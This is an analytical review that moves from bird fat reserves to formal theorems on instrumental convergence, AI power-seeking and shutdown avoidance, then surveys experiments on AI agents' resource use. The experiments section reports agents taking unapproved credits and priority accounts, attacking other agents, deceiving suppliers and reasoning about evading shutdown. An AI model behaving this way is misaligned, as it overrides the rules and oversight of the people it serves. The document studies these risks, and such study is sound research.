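None of this shows whether the chickadees are adapted to uncertainty or to hardship. Benedict, Pitera and colleagues (2021), in *Information maintenance of food sources is associated with environment, spatial cognition*, studied the same Sierra Nevada population at about 1,900 and 2,400 metres. They define a harsh environment as "simultaneously unpredictable and metabolically demanding", and use snow depth as a proxy for the frequency and severity of storms. Over five winters, the chickadees spread their visits more evenly across eight feeders when conditions were harsh, even though every feeder reliably held food. The researchers think the birds were keeping their information up to date in case one source failed. That would make sense if food were unpredictable, but also if it were predictable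 and a wasted trip could leave the bird dangerously short of energy.

The best attempt to separate the effect of cold from that of unpredictable food compares birds that live through the same cold but feed in different places. Rogers (1987), in *Predation Risk and Fasting Capacity*, used this comparison to test Lima's model of body fat. Snow can suddenly cover the food of ground feeders, while seeds and insects in trees stay within reach. Rogers compared the fat visible under the skin in four sets of birds from Michigan, Indiana and Tennessee. Ground feeders were the fattest, tree feeders the leanest, and species that used both were in between. At dawn, juncos and tree sparrows, which both feed on the ground, had larger reserves than downy woodpeckers and tufted titmice.

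Rogers and Smith (1993), in *Life‐History Theory in the Nonbreeding Period*, added climate to the comparison. Only ground feeders in harsh climates, such as Wisconsin and Michigan, had large fat reserves. If cold alone made birds store fat, tree feeders there would also have been fatter than those in mild places such as coastal British Columbia. The result is good evidence that fattening depends on the chance of losing access to food and not just on the energy a cold night uses.

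The evidence has some weaknesses. Tennessee was one of the places where Rogers found a difference in fat between ground and tree feeders in 1987, but in 1993 it counted as a mild region where both should be lean. Ground and tree feeders also belong to different families and may face different predators. Tufted titmice hide seeds, so their body fat is only part of their reserves.

Snow also reduces the total amount of food on the ground and makes it less predictable, so even this comparison can't separate the effects of uncertainty from those of scarcity. To do that in the wild, biologists would need to observe the same species in winters that are hard but steady and in winters that are mild but erratic. The chickadees' two elevations don't provide that contrast, because the higher site is colder and also has more frequent and less predictable snowfalls.

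## The formal case that AI agents will seek resources

A tit gives something up for every reserve it holds, but the argument that AI agents will gather resources starts with a case where holding more has no drawback. Much of the disagreement is about how closely real situations resemble that case.

### From basic drives to an inequality

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would, by default, have reasons to protect themselves, preserve their current goals and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "basic AI drives", although they come from planning and require no appetite. A system that makes paperclips, for instance, would expect fewer of them if someone switched it off or changed its goal. In 2012 Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue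 certain things because doing so would raise their chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that such arguments need an account of what it means to promote a goal, which might be to raise the probability of achieving it.

In a well-known example, AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turns the Earth into computers to speed up its search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

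An early mathematical version of the argument comes from Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Its core is a simple inequality. Suppose an agent can choose any plan in a set A, and new resources enlarge that set to B, which still contains every plan in A. If V is the value of the best plan in a set, then

V(B) ≥ V(A)

because the agent can always ignore the new resources and follow its old plan. In the words of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, resources are "never detrimental".

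Extra resources never lower the value of an agent's best plan, but they don't always raise it. If the best plan is worth 7 and the resources add a plan worth 9, the agent gains 2. If they add only a plan worth 3, the agent gains nothing and has no reason to acquire them.

The inequality assumes that the new resources leave every old plan available at its old value, and that acquiring and holding them uses up nothing of value. If acquiring them uses up 3 units of value, the plan worth 9 yields only 6, and the agent should do without them. Body fat violates both premises, because it slows a bird's escape and building it up requires risky feeding. The inequality also assumes that the agent can find its best plan and that nobody reacts to its new wealth. A stockpile that provokes an attack may leave its owner with worse choices than before.

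### Taking resources from places the agent ignores

Benson-Tilsen and Soares used this reasoning to ask when an agent would leave part of the world alone. Their model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent allocates resources among the regions and acts in each one, and its actions may use up resources or produce more. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and maximises the total. A "cheap lunch" is a plan that draws extra resources from a region and eventually replaces any it uses. For example, solar panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them.

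Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, sets out three theorems. First, an agent that doesn't care about a region never does worse by taking a "cheap lunch" there, provided it has the resources to spare. Second, if the proceeds would let such an agent do better elsewhere, every optimal plan extracts something from the region. Third, if an agent does care about the region, but the difference between the region's best and worst states is worth at most c to it, it will still extract resources when the gain elsewhere exceeds c.

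A toy universe made of bits shows the effect. The agent can burn a 1 in any region, which permanently scrambles that bit and releases a unit of energy. It can use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It values each region by its number of 1s, multiplied by a weight. Suppose the region where humans live has a weight of 1 and another region has a weight of 3. Burning a bit in the human region loses 1, but the energy released lets the agent gain 3 in the other region. Even with no hostility to humans, the agent keeps burning until it runs out of 1s in the human region or 0s in the other. In the general model, agents also trade and cooperate, but only while that brings them more than taking resources by force.

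Thorstad finds the results plausible but unsurprising. People who don't care about coffee beans grind them up every morning, and an AI that didn't care about humans would treat them badly too. The theorems don't show that an AI would be indifferent to humans. If its designers gave the human region a weight of 3 and the other a weight of 1, resources would flow towards the humans. Thorstad also suggests that designers could limit how much utility an agent can gain, make it averse to risk, or have it ignore acts that humans would probably judge catastrophic.

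The danger described in the third theorem is still real. A moderate concern for humans protects them only if the agent's other goals don't offer a larger gain. If those goals can always use more resources, that gain may eventually exceed any fixed c.

### Counting reward functions

A theorem about what most agents would do has to cover many goals at once. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves such a theorem for Markov decision processes, the standard setting of reinforcement learning. Such a process has a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight future rewards get. The agent always acts optimally for its reward function.

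Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average value that an optimal agent could get from it, taken over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the best total reward achievable from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer influence it. The factor in front converts the total to a reward per step.

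Suppose the reward for each state is an independent draw between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of one draw, or 1/2. An agent that can pick either of two states and stay there gets the better of two draws, which averages 2/3. With n such states the average is n/(n + 1), so the third option adds 1/12 and the tenth less than 1/100. The gains shrink because an extra option helps only if its reward is higher than all the others.

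These averages depend on the distribution of rewards, so the main theorems count permutations of the rewards instead. Suppose an agent can end up shut down or in one of two other lasting states, and the rewards for the three are 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, and the agent avoids it in the other four.

The general proof pairs reward functions. If a reward function makes a smaller set of options better than a larger set containing a copy of it, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes the larger set better. So for any reward function, the smaller set is better under at most half of the permutations.

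Pairing guarantees only that the larger set does at least as well as the smaller. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later gave stronger figures in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). In an environment with one shutdown state and three others where the agent can stay, avoiding shutdown is best under at least three-quarters of the permutations. In Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately. These figures assume an agent that maximises its long-run average reward.

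Turner and colleagues' theorems cover keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. They only conjecture that optimal agents also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They add that trained systems are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the situation.

They also show that the definition of power doesn't guarantee that seeking it is optimal. In one example, a route that leaves three destinations open has a power of 3/4, and a route that leaves two open has a power of 2/3. Yet the first route is optimal in only a third of cases, because it is a detour for an agent that already knows it wants one of the two destinations the second route also reaches.

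### Biases, guarantees and near-absolute power

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gave an agent random desires and got weaker results. If two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many sets of desires favour each one. If desires for different outcomes are independent and symmetrically distributed around the same average, the two acts are equally likely to be the better one.

In more complicated choices, Gallow found that an agent with randomly chosen desires is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires, or give it more choices later. A bias here means only that the agent is more likely to pick an option than it would be if it chose at random.

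The first bias can be small. Suppose an agent's desire for each outcome is drawn from the same bell curve. The agent can choose among three acts. One has a certain outcome, and the other two each lead to a coin flip between two outcomes, with all five outcomes different. The agent picks the certain act about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32%. Averaging over two outcomes makes an act less likely to be either very good or very bad.

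Gallow found no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the biases support predictions of catastrophe weakly at best. An obvious objection is that resources usually bring more choices later, but a plan to acquire them may also leave more to chance, so the biases can conflict. When a critic described one such decision, Gallow had "no idea which of these biases will win out".

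Another objection is that desires aren't independent, since an agent that values one world full of paperclips will probably value a similar one. Gallow answered that anyone who rejects the model's random desires should say which distribution to use instead. This is fair, because a claim about "most goals" has no definite meaning without a way to count them.

Like Turner and colleagues, Gallow finds that random goals favour having more choices later. Their results differ partly because Gallow's even odds apply to two acts with fixed consequences, while Turner and colleagues compare situations that allow further choices.

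Gallow also warned that power can be defined in a way that makes it trivially useful, for instance as the ability to pursue one's ends at no cost. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, accepts that the basic theorems are elementary but thinks they can still be informative. Tarsney's framework is a decision tree in which every position gives the agent a set of lotteries over final outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utilities are random, with no outcome favoured in advance.

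Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of convergence. A goal is weakly convergent if a random agent, choosing between two positions, is at least as likely to pick the one that ranks higher by that goal. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to pick that position, and absolutely convergent if the agent picks it with probability 1. The strength depends on how one defines greater power:

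| What the more powerful position offers | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and more | More often than not |
| An improvement on the other in every direction | With probability 1 |
| Every lottery the other offers and more, after relabelling outcomes | At least as often as the other |
| An improvement in every direction, after relabelling outcomes | More often than not |

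As an example of the first row, suppose one position offers outcome X and the other offers a choice between X and Y. Half of all random agents prefer Y and so take the second position. The rest prefer X, which they can get from either position. If this second group chooses at random, 75% of all agents take the more powerful position.

All-purpose resources such as money, energy or computing capacity could meet the condition in the second row if they make an agent better at pursuing any end. The agent would then accept at least a small risk to get them. Tarsney calls this an idealisation, because nearly every real choice closes off some possibilities while opening others.

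No definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely. In another, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that likes nine outcomes and dislikes one gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 0.92 from the second, so it prefers the first. An agent that likes only one outcome gets 0.11 from the first and 0.25 from the second, so it prefers the second, where it has a better chance of getting the outcome it likes.

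The ranking is much clearer when one position gives near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every agent would value that position highly. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to be most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining such power, unless seeking it would require great sacrifices or their prospects without it are already very good.

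A calculation shows why the exceptions matter. Suppose the agent's worst outcome is worth 0 and its best is worth 1, and that a bid for absolute power brings the best if it succeeds and the worst if it fails. If the agent expects v without trying, it should try only if its chance of success is above v. An agent that expects 0.2 should try if its chance is above 20%, but one that expects 0.99 should try only if its chance is above 99%. The thesis may predict little in a world of many competing agents, where none has a realistic chance of anything like absolute power.

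An agent can also have power without taking it from others. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who would each accept whatever toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. Agents have to compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to one another.

### From useful to catastrophic

Even if resources help with most goals, it doesn't follow that agents will take them from everyone else. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

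- **Goal Realization:** certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help most people achieve their aims, but most wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which may seek power without destroying all their competitors.

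The informal argument for the third claim relies on training going wrong. Developers may reward the wrong thing, or a system may learn a goal that works in training and fails elsewhere. One agent, rewarded when it saw few dry tomato plants, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but thinks that catastrophe requires far worse ones. An AI that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea has the wrong goal but isn't dangerous. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or value something else enough to outweigh it.

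Thorstad also argues that modern language models understand instructions too well to make the crudest mistakes. When asked to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence about behaviour, because a model can give the right answer in a conversation and still act differently when it has a task and tools. Experiments on AI agents test that behaviour more directly.

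Thorstad's first objection is that the theorems don't show that agents will seek power over people. An agent might resist shutdown without trying to rule anyone, and an agent that seeks a better position to achieve its goals might have a goal such as saving the whales.

The next objection is a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless dreams that the agent can never leave. In one dream, it counts sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and the rest of the world has three, the permutation argument implies that about 97% of reward functions favour entering Dreamland. If that is right, developers have an easy safety measure. But if it is wrong because the agent would regard all the dreams as much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents want, and the count against shutdown is suspect too.

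The last objection is that permutations don't explain how an agent comes to have its goals. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 is not close to having the opposite values just because the numbers are easy to swap. Adding more possible crimes to the list doesn't make that person more likely to commit one.

Defenders can partly answer the Dreamland objection. Energy and materials make possible outcomes that differ in ways that matter for many goals, such as factories, telescopes or hospitals, rather than a thousand versions of one dream. But this answer requires judging which differences matter to an agent, and counting outcomes was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

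Tarsney's reply to the worry about real goals is more modest. If most possible goals favour power, developers shouldn't be extremely confident, before deploying a highly capable agent, that training has removed any tendency to seek power. Even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be cause for concern. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good reward functions, but warn that ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. Neither reply establishes Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Tarsney leaves open whether real AI systems will have goals anything like random ones, and whether alignment will be difficult.

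### A modest goal and an uncertain world

An agent with a limited goal can still use extra resources to improve its chances of achieving it. Suppose an agent has to send one message, and each transmitter it acquires has an independent 10% chance of failing. One transmitter gives a 90% chance of success, two give 99% and three give 99.9%. The goal is bounded because nothing is better than certain success, but each additional transmitter still raises the chance of success slightly.

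Each transmitter adds a tenth as much to the agent's chance of success as the one before. If holding one is as bad for the agent as losing 0.1 percentage points of that chance, the third is worth having and the fourth isn't. Making the harm of holding one a thousand times smaller raises the best number only from three to six. The reserve equation for body fat behaves similarly.

A finite limit exists even if the benefits shrink in some other pattern. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and each unit reduces the payoff by c. An agent with n units has an expected payoff of at most 1 − cn, so any stock larger than 1/c is worse than having nothing. This limit disappears when c is 0. If every extra unit then still raises the chance of success slightly, no finite stock is best.

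A finite stock can still be large. It depends on how fast the remaining risk declines, as this comparison shows:

| Cost per unit, in lost chance of success | Best stock if each unit cuts the risk of failure tenfold | Best stock if the risk with n units is 1/(n + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 3 | 31 |
| 0.0001 percentage points | 6 | 999 |
| None | No finite limit | No finite limit |

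Other goals have no upper bound, such as making as many paperclips as possible. If every unit of material makes another paperclip, and the agent values each paperclip more than what it gives up to get the material, it never has a reason to stop acquiring material.

For the limit to work, the drawbacks of acquiring resources must also count in the agent's own goal. Electricity bills, delay and the risk of discovery may reduce its chance of success, but harm to other people doesn't unless the agent cares about them or they can respond. An agent may therefore do great harm to everyone else without setting back its own goal.

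A bounded agent with good prospects should also avoid risky ways of acquiring more. If its chance of success is 99.9%, a new plan can add at most 0.1 percentage points, so even a 0.2% risk that the plan ruins everything makes it a bad choice. The agent still has reason to acquire resources when doing so is safe and free. An agent with poor prospects has less to lose and may be right to gamble, as a bird may be when its safe food patch holds too little to get it through the night.

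More of the same resource doesn't protect against a failure that affects every unit at once. If there is a 1% chance that a power cut disables all the transmitters, adding transmitters can't raise the chance of success above 99%. The agent would gain more from a separate power supply or from control over the grid. If the shared risk is that someone will switch the agent off, it has a motive to prevent that for the same reason, even though its only goal is to send one message.

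### Not knowing what one will want

An agent may also be unsure what it will have to do later, which gives it a separate reason to keep its options open. Kreps studied this case using restaurant menus. An assistant that will receive its instructions tomorrow should hesitate to spend its whole budget today, even if the rest of the world is perfectly predictable.

Turner and colleagues' definition of power measures the value of this flexibility if the average over reward functions represents the agent's own uncertainty, not just an observer's. In the earlier example, an agent that doesn't yet know its rewards expects 1/2 from one lasting state, 2/3 from a choice of two, and 3/4 from a choice of three. It should therefore give up at most 1/6 for the second option and 1/12 for the third.

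But an agent that is uncertain about its future goals won't always prepare for them. An agent that cares only about paperclips, and learns that someone may soon make it care about stamps, has no reason to save wire for stamp collecting. Omohundro's argument implies that it should try to prevent the change. Tarsney avoids this complication by assuming that agents are certain their utilities will stay the same. Kreps's reasoning applies to an agent whose lasting goal is to do whatever someone will ask of it, or one that expects to learn more about what it already values.

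Such an agent can keep options open without acquiring anything. Turner and colleagues describe a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase immediately, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. The agent can also reduce its uncertainty by asking what people want. In Tarsney's framework, free information never shrinks the set of lotteries available to an agent, because the agent can always act as if it had learned nothing. An assistant that can ask a question before it acts may need a smaller reserve of resources than one that must prepare for every possible answer.

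## Experiments on resource use by AI agents

The theorems about power concern agents that always choose the best plan for a fixed goal. Most AI agents in use today are language models, which are trained to predict human text and then to follow instructions. Researchers can't simply look up what goals such a model has, if any, so they give it resources to manage and record what it does.

### Simulated creatures that need energy

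Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, had language models control simulated agents on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving used 2 units of energy and staying put used 1. Stepping onto a food source gave an agent 50 units, and food grew back over time. Depending on the experiment, an agent could also give energy to others, kill them and take their energy, or use 150 units to produce an offspring. The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and gave them no goal of surviving or reproducing.

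The behaviour closest to saving appeared in an experiment with plenty of food and no fighting or sharing, which used only GPT-4o-mini because a growing population was expensive to run. Most agents reproduced when they had little more than the required 150 units of energy, but a minority built up considerably more first. Masumori and Ikegami interpret this as a range of strategies, some more conservative than others. A larger stock would be a sensible precaution, since a parent with exactly 150 units has none left after reproducing. But an agent that delayed reproducing for a few turns for some other reason would also have more energy, because food was plentiful and each meal provided 50 units.

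In another experiment, food was concentrated in two patches and the population was capped at 60. Once GPT-4.1-mini agents had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, they settled in the patches and mostly stayed put. GPT-4o agents kept exploring, although moving used twice as much energy as staying put. They may have been looking for more food or just moving about.

In some trials, Masumori and Ikegami started two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. They ran these trials with the standard instructions and again with an added sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

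| Model | Attacked, standard wording | Attacked, game wording | Shared, standard wording | Shared, game wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
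| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the paper's text contradicts its table about which wording stopped the attacks.)

Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, so there were probably only six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the standard wording and one of six with the game wording. A gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

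Masumori and Ikegami describe these results as evidence of "genuine survival instincts". They suggest that GPT-4o attacked less in the game because its earlier aggression had been a real response to danger. But the model could just as easily have been continuing a survival story in one case and a friendlier story in the other. The researchers supplied much of the survival story. Their instructions warned that agents without energy die, and let them "attack and kill other agents" for their energy. Each turn, the agent received a report of its age in "steps survived", its descendants and any attacks on it, and had to describe its thoughts and feelings. In preliminary runs, milder words for attacking made little difference, but the warning about death apparently stayed in.

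Other simulations have the same weakness. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), where language models share a fishery and make their own laws, a single sentence of framing changed how readily agents sacrificed themselves or each other. The agents were much less willing to exile a member when they had resources left over. The instructions in *MicroVerse* (2026), another survival simulation, list hoarding among the things an agent might do, so an agent that hoards there may only be following that suggestion.

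Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to fetch treasure. When the route crossed poison that the agents had been warned would kill them, GPT-4o's compliance fell from 100% to 33.3%, while GPT-4.1, Claude-Sonnet-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro complied every time. But those three models got only about half as far as on the safe route, presumably because the poison killed them. An agent that turned back may have abandoned a task it had little chance of finishing.

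None of these experiments tests the insurance hypothesis, because Masumori and Ikegami varied how much food there was and where it grew, but not how predictable it was. Scarcity also has no consistent effect on such agents. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents earn energy by doing jobs and use it by thinking and acting. When the researchers halved the number of jobs, the larger models stayed active for fewer rounds, but three small models lasted to the end and two agents became more efficient in the cooperative version.

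### Models that overshoot a target

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026) tested whether language models would stop consuming when they had enough. They gave two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, four tasks, each reduced to a few numbers. Each model did each task ten times, for 100 steps per run. At every step, the model received the current state, its latest rewards and the full history, and replied with one or two numbers.

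In the simplest task, each model had to keep one variable near a target. The variable changed at random, falling by about one unit a step on average, and the model could add to it but not reduce it. Both models mostly succeeded. When they had two independent variables to manage, they sometimes drove one far above its target. In the most extreme run, GPT-4o mini managed both variables sensibly for a few steps, then added ever larger amounts to one until it was 10,984 units above its target of 100.

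This was a failure of regulation, not prudent saving. The model earned one point for each unit it consumed, but once a variable was more than ten units from its target, it lost ten points per step for each unit of that gap. Near the end of that run, it was earning 325 points per step and losing about 110,000. The surplus was also useless as a reserve, because it would have lasted about 11,000 steps at the usual rate of decline.

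In another task, the model could add a total of up to ten units to two stocks at each step. Returns shrank as a stock grew, and the model lost points if the stocks were unequal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first stock from the eleventh step onwards. It ended with 1,076 units in the first stock and 154 in the second. Ten more units would have earned nearly seven times as much in the second stock as in the first. The models did better when the instructions hinted that balance was beneficial, but they still failed in some runs.

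The models didn't always take too much, though. In a task where they harvested a crop that regrows faster when more of it is left, Claude 3.5 Haiku overharvested, but GPT-4o mini let the crop reach its maximum and then harvested less than it could have.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several possible explanations. One is self-imitation, in which the model continues the pattern of its own recent answers and loses track of its instructions. Models may also fall back on maximising when they are unsure, or treat rewards as a simple sum, which can lead them to pursue one objective and neglect the other. A long, repetitive task might also change a model's internal state in ways that make its behaviour more erratic. Self-imitation fits the most extreme run well, because near the end the model added 310, 315, 320 and then 325 units, as if continuing a number series. It explains less well why the numbers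 began to rise.

The failures often came after a competent start, so the models seem to have understood the tasks. But Pihlakas and Kuriakose give examples of failures without saying how often each kind occurred, and much newer models have since replaced both models they tested. The study shows that language models can fail in this way, though current models may not.

### Breaking rules to get resources

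*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten newer models on realistic computer tasks. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually prohibited. In one, a model whose team was short of money for cloud services could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, a model that needed computing time before a deadline could submit its job through a higher-priority account. The models used shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%.

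The models took the shortcut more often when it was useful. When the shortcut was forbidden and the approved procedure was available, they took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the approved procedure, the number rose to 37. When the researchers permitted the shortcut, the reported percentages imply that models used it in 17 of 210 runs if it helped and in only one if it didn't. Telling a model that success was critical made no difference.

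These results give the instrumental argument some support, since the models seldom took resources they had no use for. The results also show no sign that the models were building reserves. In one run, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and transferred exactly 500 from another team, leaving itself no reserve for a later shortage. GPT-5.5 faced the same obstacle, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In 74 of the 83 cases that the transcripts clearly supported, the model had tried the approved procedure first.

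Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut. The short tasks left little time for a stockpile to become useful, so the results may not apply to agents that work for months.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested whether instrumental behaviour increases during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for reaching goals. The researchers gave the same 76 prompts to OLMo-3-7B-Think at 16 points in its training. A second model judged whether each answer contained instrumental reasoning, such as plans to evade shutdown or self-replicate. The share of such answers was 25.0% after the model had learned from example answers and 38.2% after it had learned which answers people prefer. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers first raised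 the share to 46.1%, then lowered it to 11.8%.

So the training didn't steadily make this model more instrumental. The exact percentages are less reliable, because a different judging model agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at the peak. The researchers also capped the length of answers, so if the model reasoned at greater length later in training, some of the decline could come from answers that were cut off. Written answers are only weak evidence of how a model would act.

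### How much cash do AI managers keep?

Much like body fat, a company's cash keeps it going when income stops. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) had eleven models manage the finances of a simulated lending company for 132 months. The company began with $15 million and failed if its cash fell below zero. Its income and expenses fluctuated at random, and the economy moved through good and bad periods that the models couldn't foresee. Each month a model could update the accounts, try to raise money, or do nothing. New money took one to six months to arrive, so a model that waited until cash was low risked running out.

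Only 16% of the runs lasted the full 132 months. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the economy turned bad and most models still had little more than their original $15 million. Two finance professionals took the same test and both survived. They built cash quickly in the first 20 months, to a peak of more than $150 million. The best model, the small Qwen3.5-9B, also built a large buffer and survived 80% of its runs.

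Most of the models therefore saved too little, which is the opposite of hoarding. They may have done so without ever considering a larger reserve. GPT-5.4, for example, looked into the company's situation in the first month, never repeated the analysis, and did nothing in 99% of its turns. The professionals' reserve is also hard to interpret, because the final score included every dollar of remaining cash, so raising money could improve the score whether or not a recession came.

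The same difficulty is more obvious in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which models run a vending machine business for a year. According to Epoch AI's summary of the test, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*, the business faces late deliveries, dishonest suppliers and demands for refunds, so spare cash would be useful. But the score is the bank balance at the end. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that models start with $500 and try to make as much money as possible. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515. Some models deceived suppliers, which is a reason for concern about how they pursue profit, but not evidence that they seek money unprompted.

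AI agents accumulated much less in tests with real money. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models devised their own businesses and tried to maximize profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three leading models each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, after spending very little and selling nothing. Someone looking only at its bank balance might mistake this inactivity for careful protection of a reserve.

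In another test, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300 and were told to make as much money as possible. None earned any revenue. Some pestered strangers in ways that no responsible business would, but almost all of them chose to stay idle most of the time.

### Agents that learn from rewards alone

Language models learn habits from human writing, and these carry over into every experiment. Agents that learn a simulated world from scratch, using only rewards, don't have these habits, so they are easier to compare with animals.

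In *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents*, Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues (2026) trained groups of agents in a world with two kinds of food. One was a wild plant that gave a small reward, and the other gave a large reward but needed care because a weed tended to crowd it out. When wild food was scarce, agents that gave enough weight to future rewards learned to farm, removing weeds in summer and spreading water and seeds in winter. Agents that gave future rewards less weight never did. When wild food was abundant, even far-sighted agents kept foraging, although farming might have brought them more.

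The researchers then made wild food plentiful again, and the farmers kept farming. They had simply learned a way of getting food that still worked well, though their behavior could look like insurance against a shortage. In groups of more than about five, farming failed to develop because some agents ate the crop without helping to grow it. Hoarding birds face a similar problem with thieves. Farming could spread in larger groups when successful agents passed on what they had learned to new ones. The agents couldn't store food, so they were investing in future supplies without building a reserve.

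*Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) trained agents to maximise empowerment, a measure of an agent's control over its future. In Crafter, a game of gathering and building, the agents learned to collect materials and tools, which they used up when they switched to a particular skill. This fits the formal claim that resources give an agent more options. But the result can't show that agents with other goals will also seek control, because the training rewarded control.

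An agent's incentive to stockpile depends on its reward. The simulated foragers in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) earn rewards for keeping their food, drink, energy and health above half the maximum. They have a reason to keep some margin above that level in case they can't find food for a while, but they get no direct reward for a larger stock.

### Four explanations for resource-seeking

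People use the term "resource-seeking" for at least four kinds of behaviour, each with its own explanation. Often an agent is just doing its task. The vending machine operators gathered money because that was their assignment, and GLM-5.1 broke a rule to get the credits it needed to finish its work. This behaviour should stop once the task no longer needs the resource. It can still harm others, but it doesn't show a tendency to acquire more than the task requires.

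An agent may also be insuring itself against a shortage, but none of these experiments varied how predictable supplies were while keeping the average supply the same. The closest example is the cash buffer that Qwen3.5-9B built, though the score rewarded cash anyway.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that trading agents with low stocks had 58% higher odds of sending messages that a judging model classed as misaligned. The link was weaker, and no longer statistically significant, when other models did the judging. If the link is real, the agents may have been misleading others to get supplies, or just checking fewer facts when they were busy. Either would be a reaction to scarcity rather than insurance against it, which has to come before the shortage.

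A third possibility is that the agent fails to stop. The sign is a surplus that makes the agent worse off by its own measure of success, as in the run that ended nearly 11,000 units over target. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports a milder case, in which a simulated forager came close to the best rule for when to leave a patch of food that is running out, but tended to stay too long. The forager couldn't see its whole environment, so some of the delay may have been a reasonable response to not knowing what it would find elsewhere.

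Finally, a language model may be imitating human text. It might save because people save, or attack because starving characters in stories attack. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) found that 31% of the saving rates a language model recommended were multiples of 10%, far more than an economic model of lifetime saving would produce. When a simulated client lost a job and about half of their income, the language model recommended cutting spending by a similar percentage. Someone using savings as insurance would draw on them to keep spending steadier. But real people also cut back when they lose their jobs, so the language model may have picked up both the round numbers and the spending cuts from human writing.

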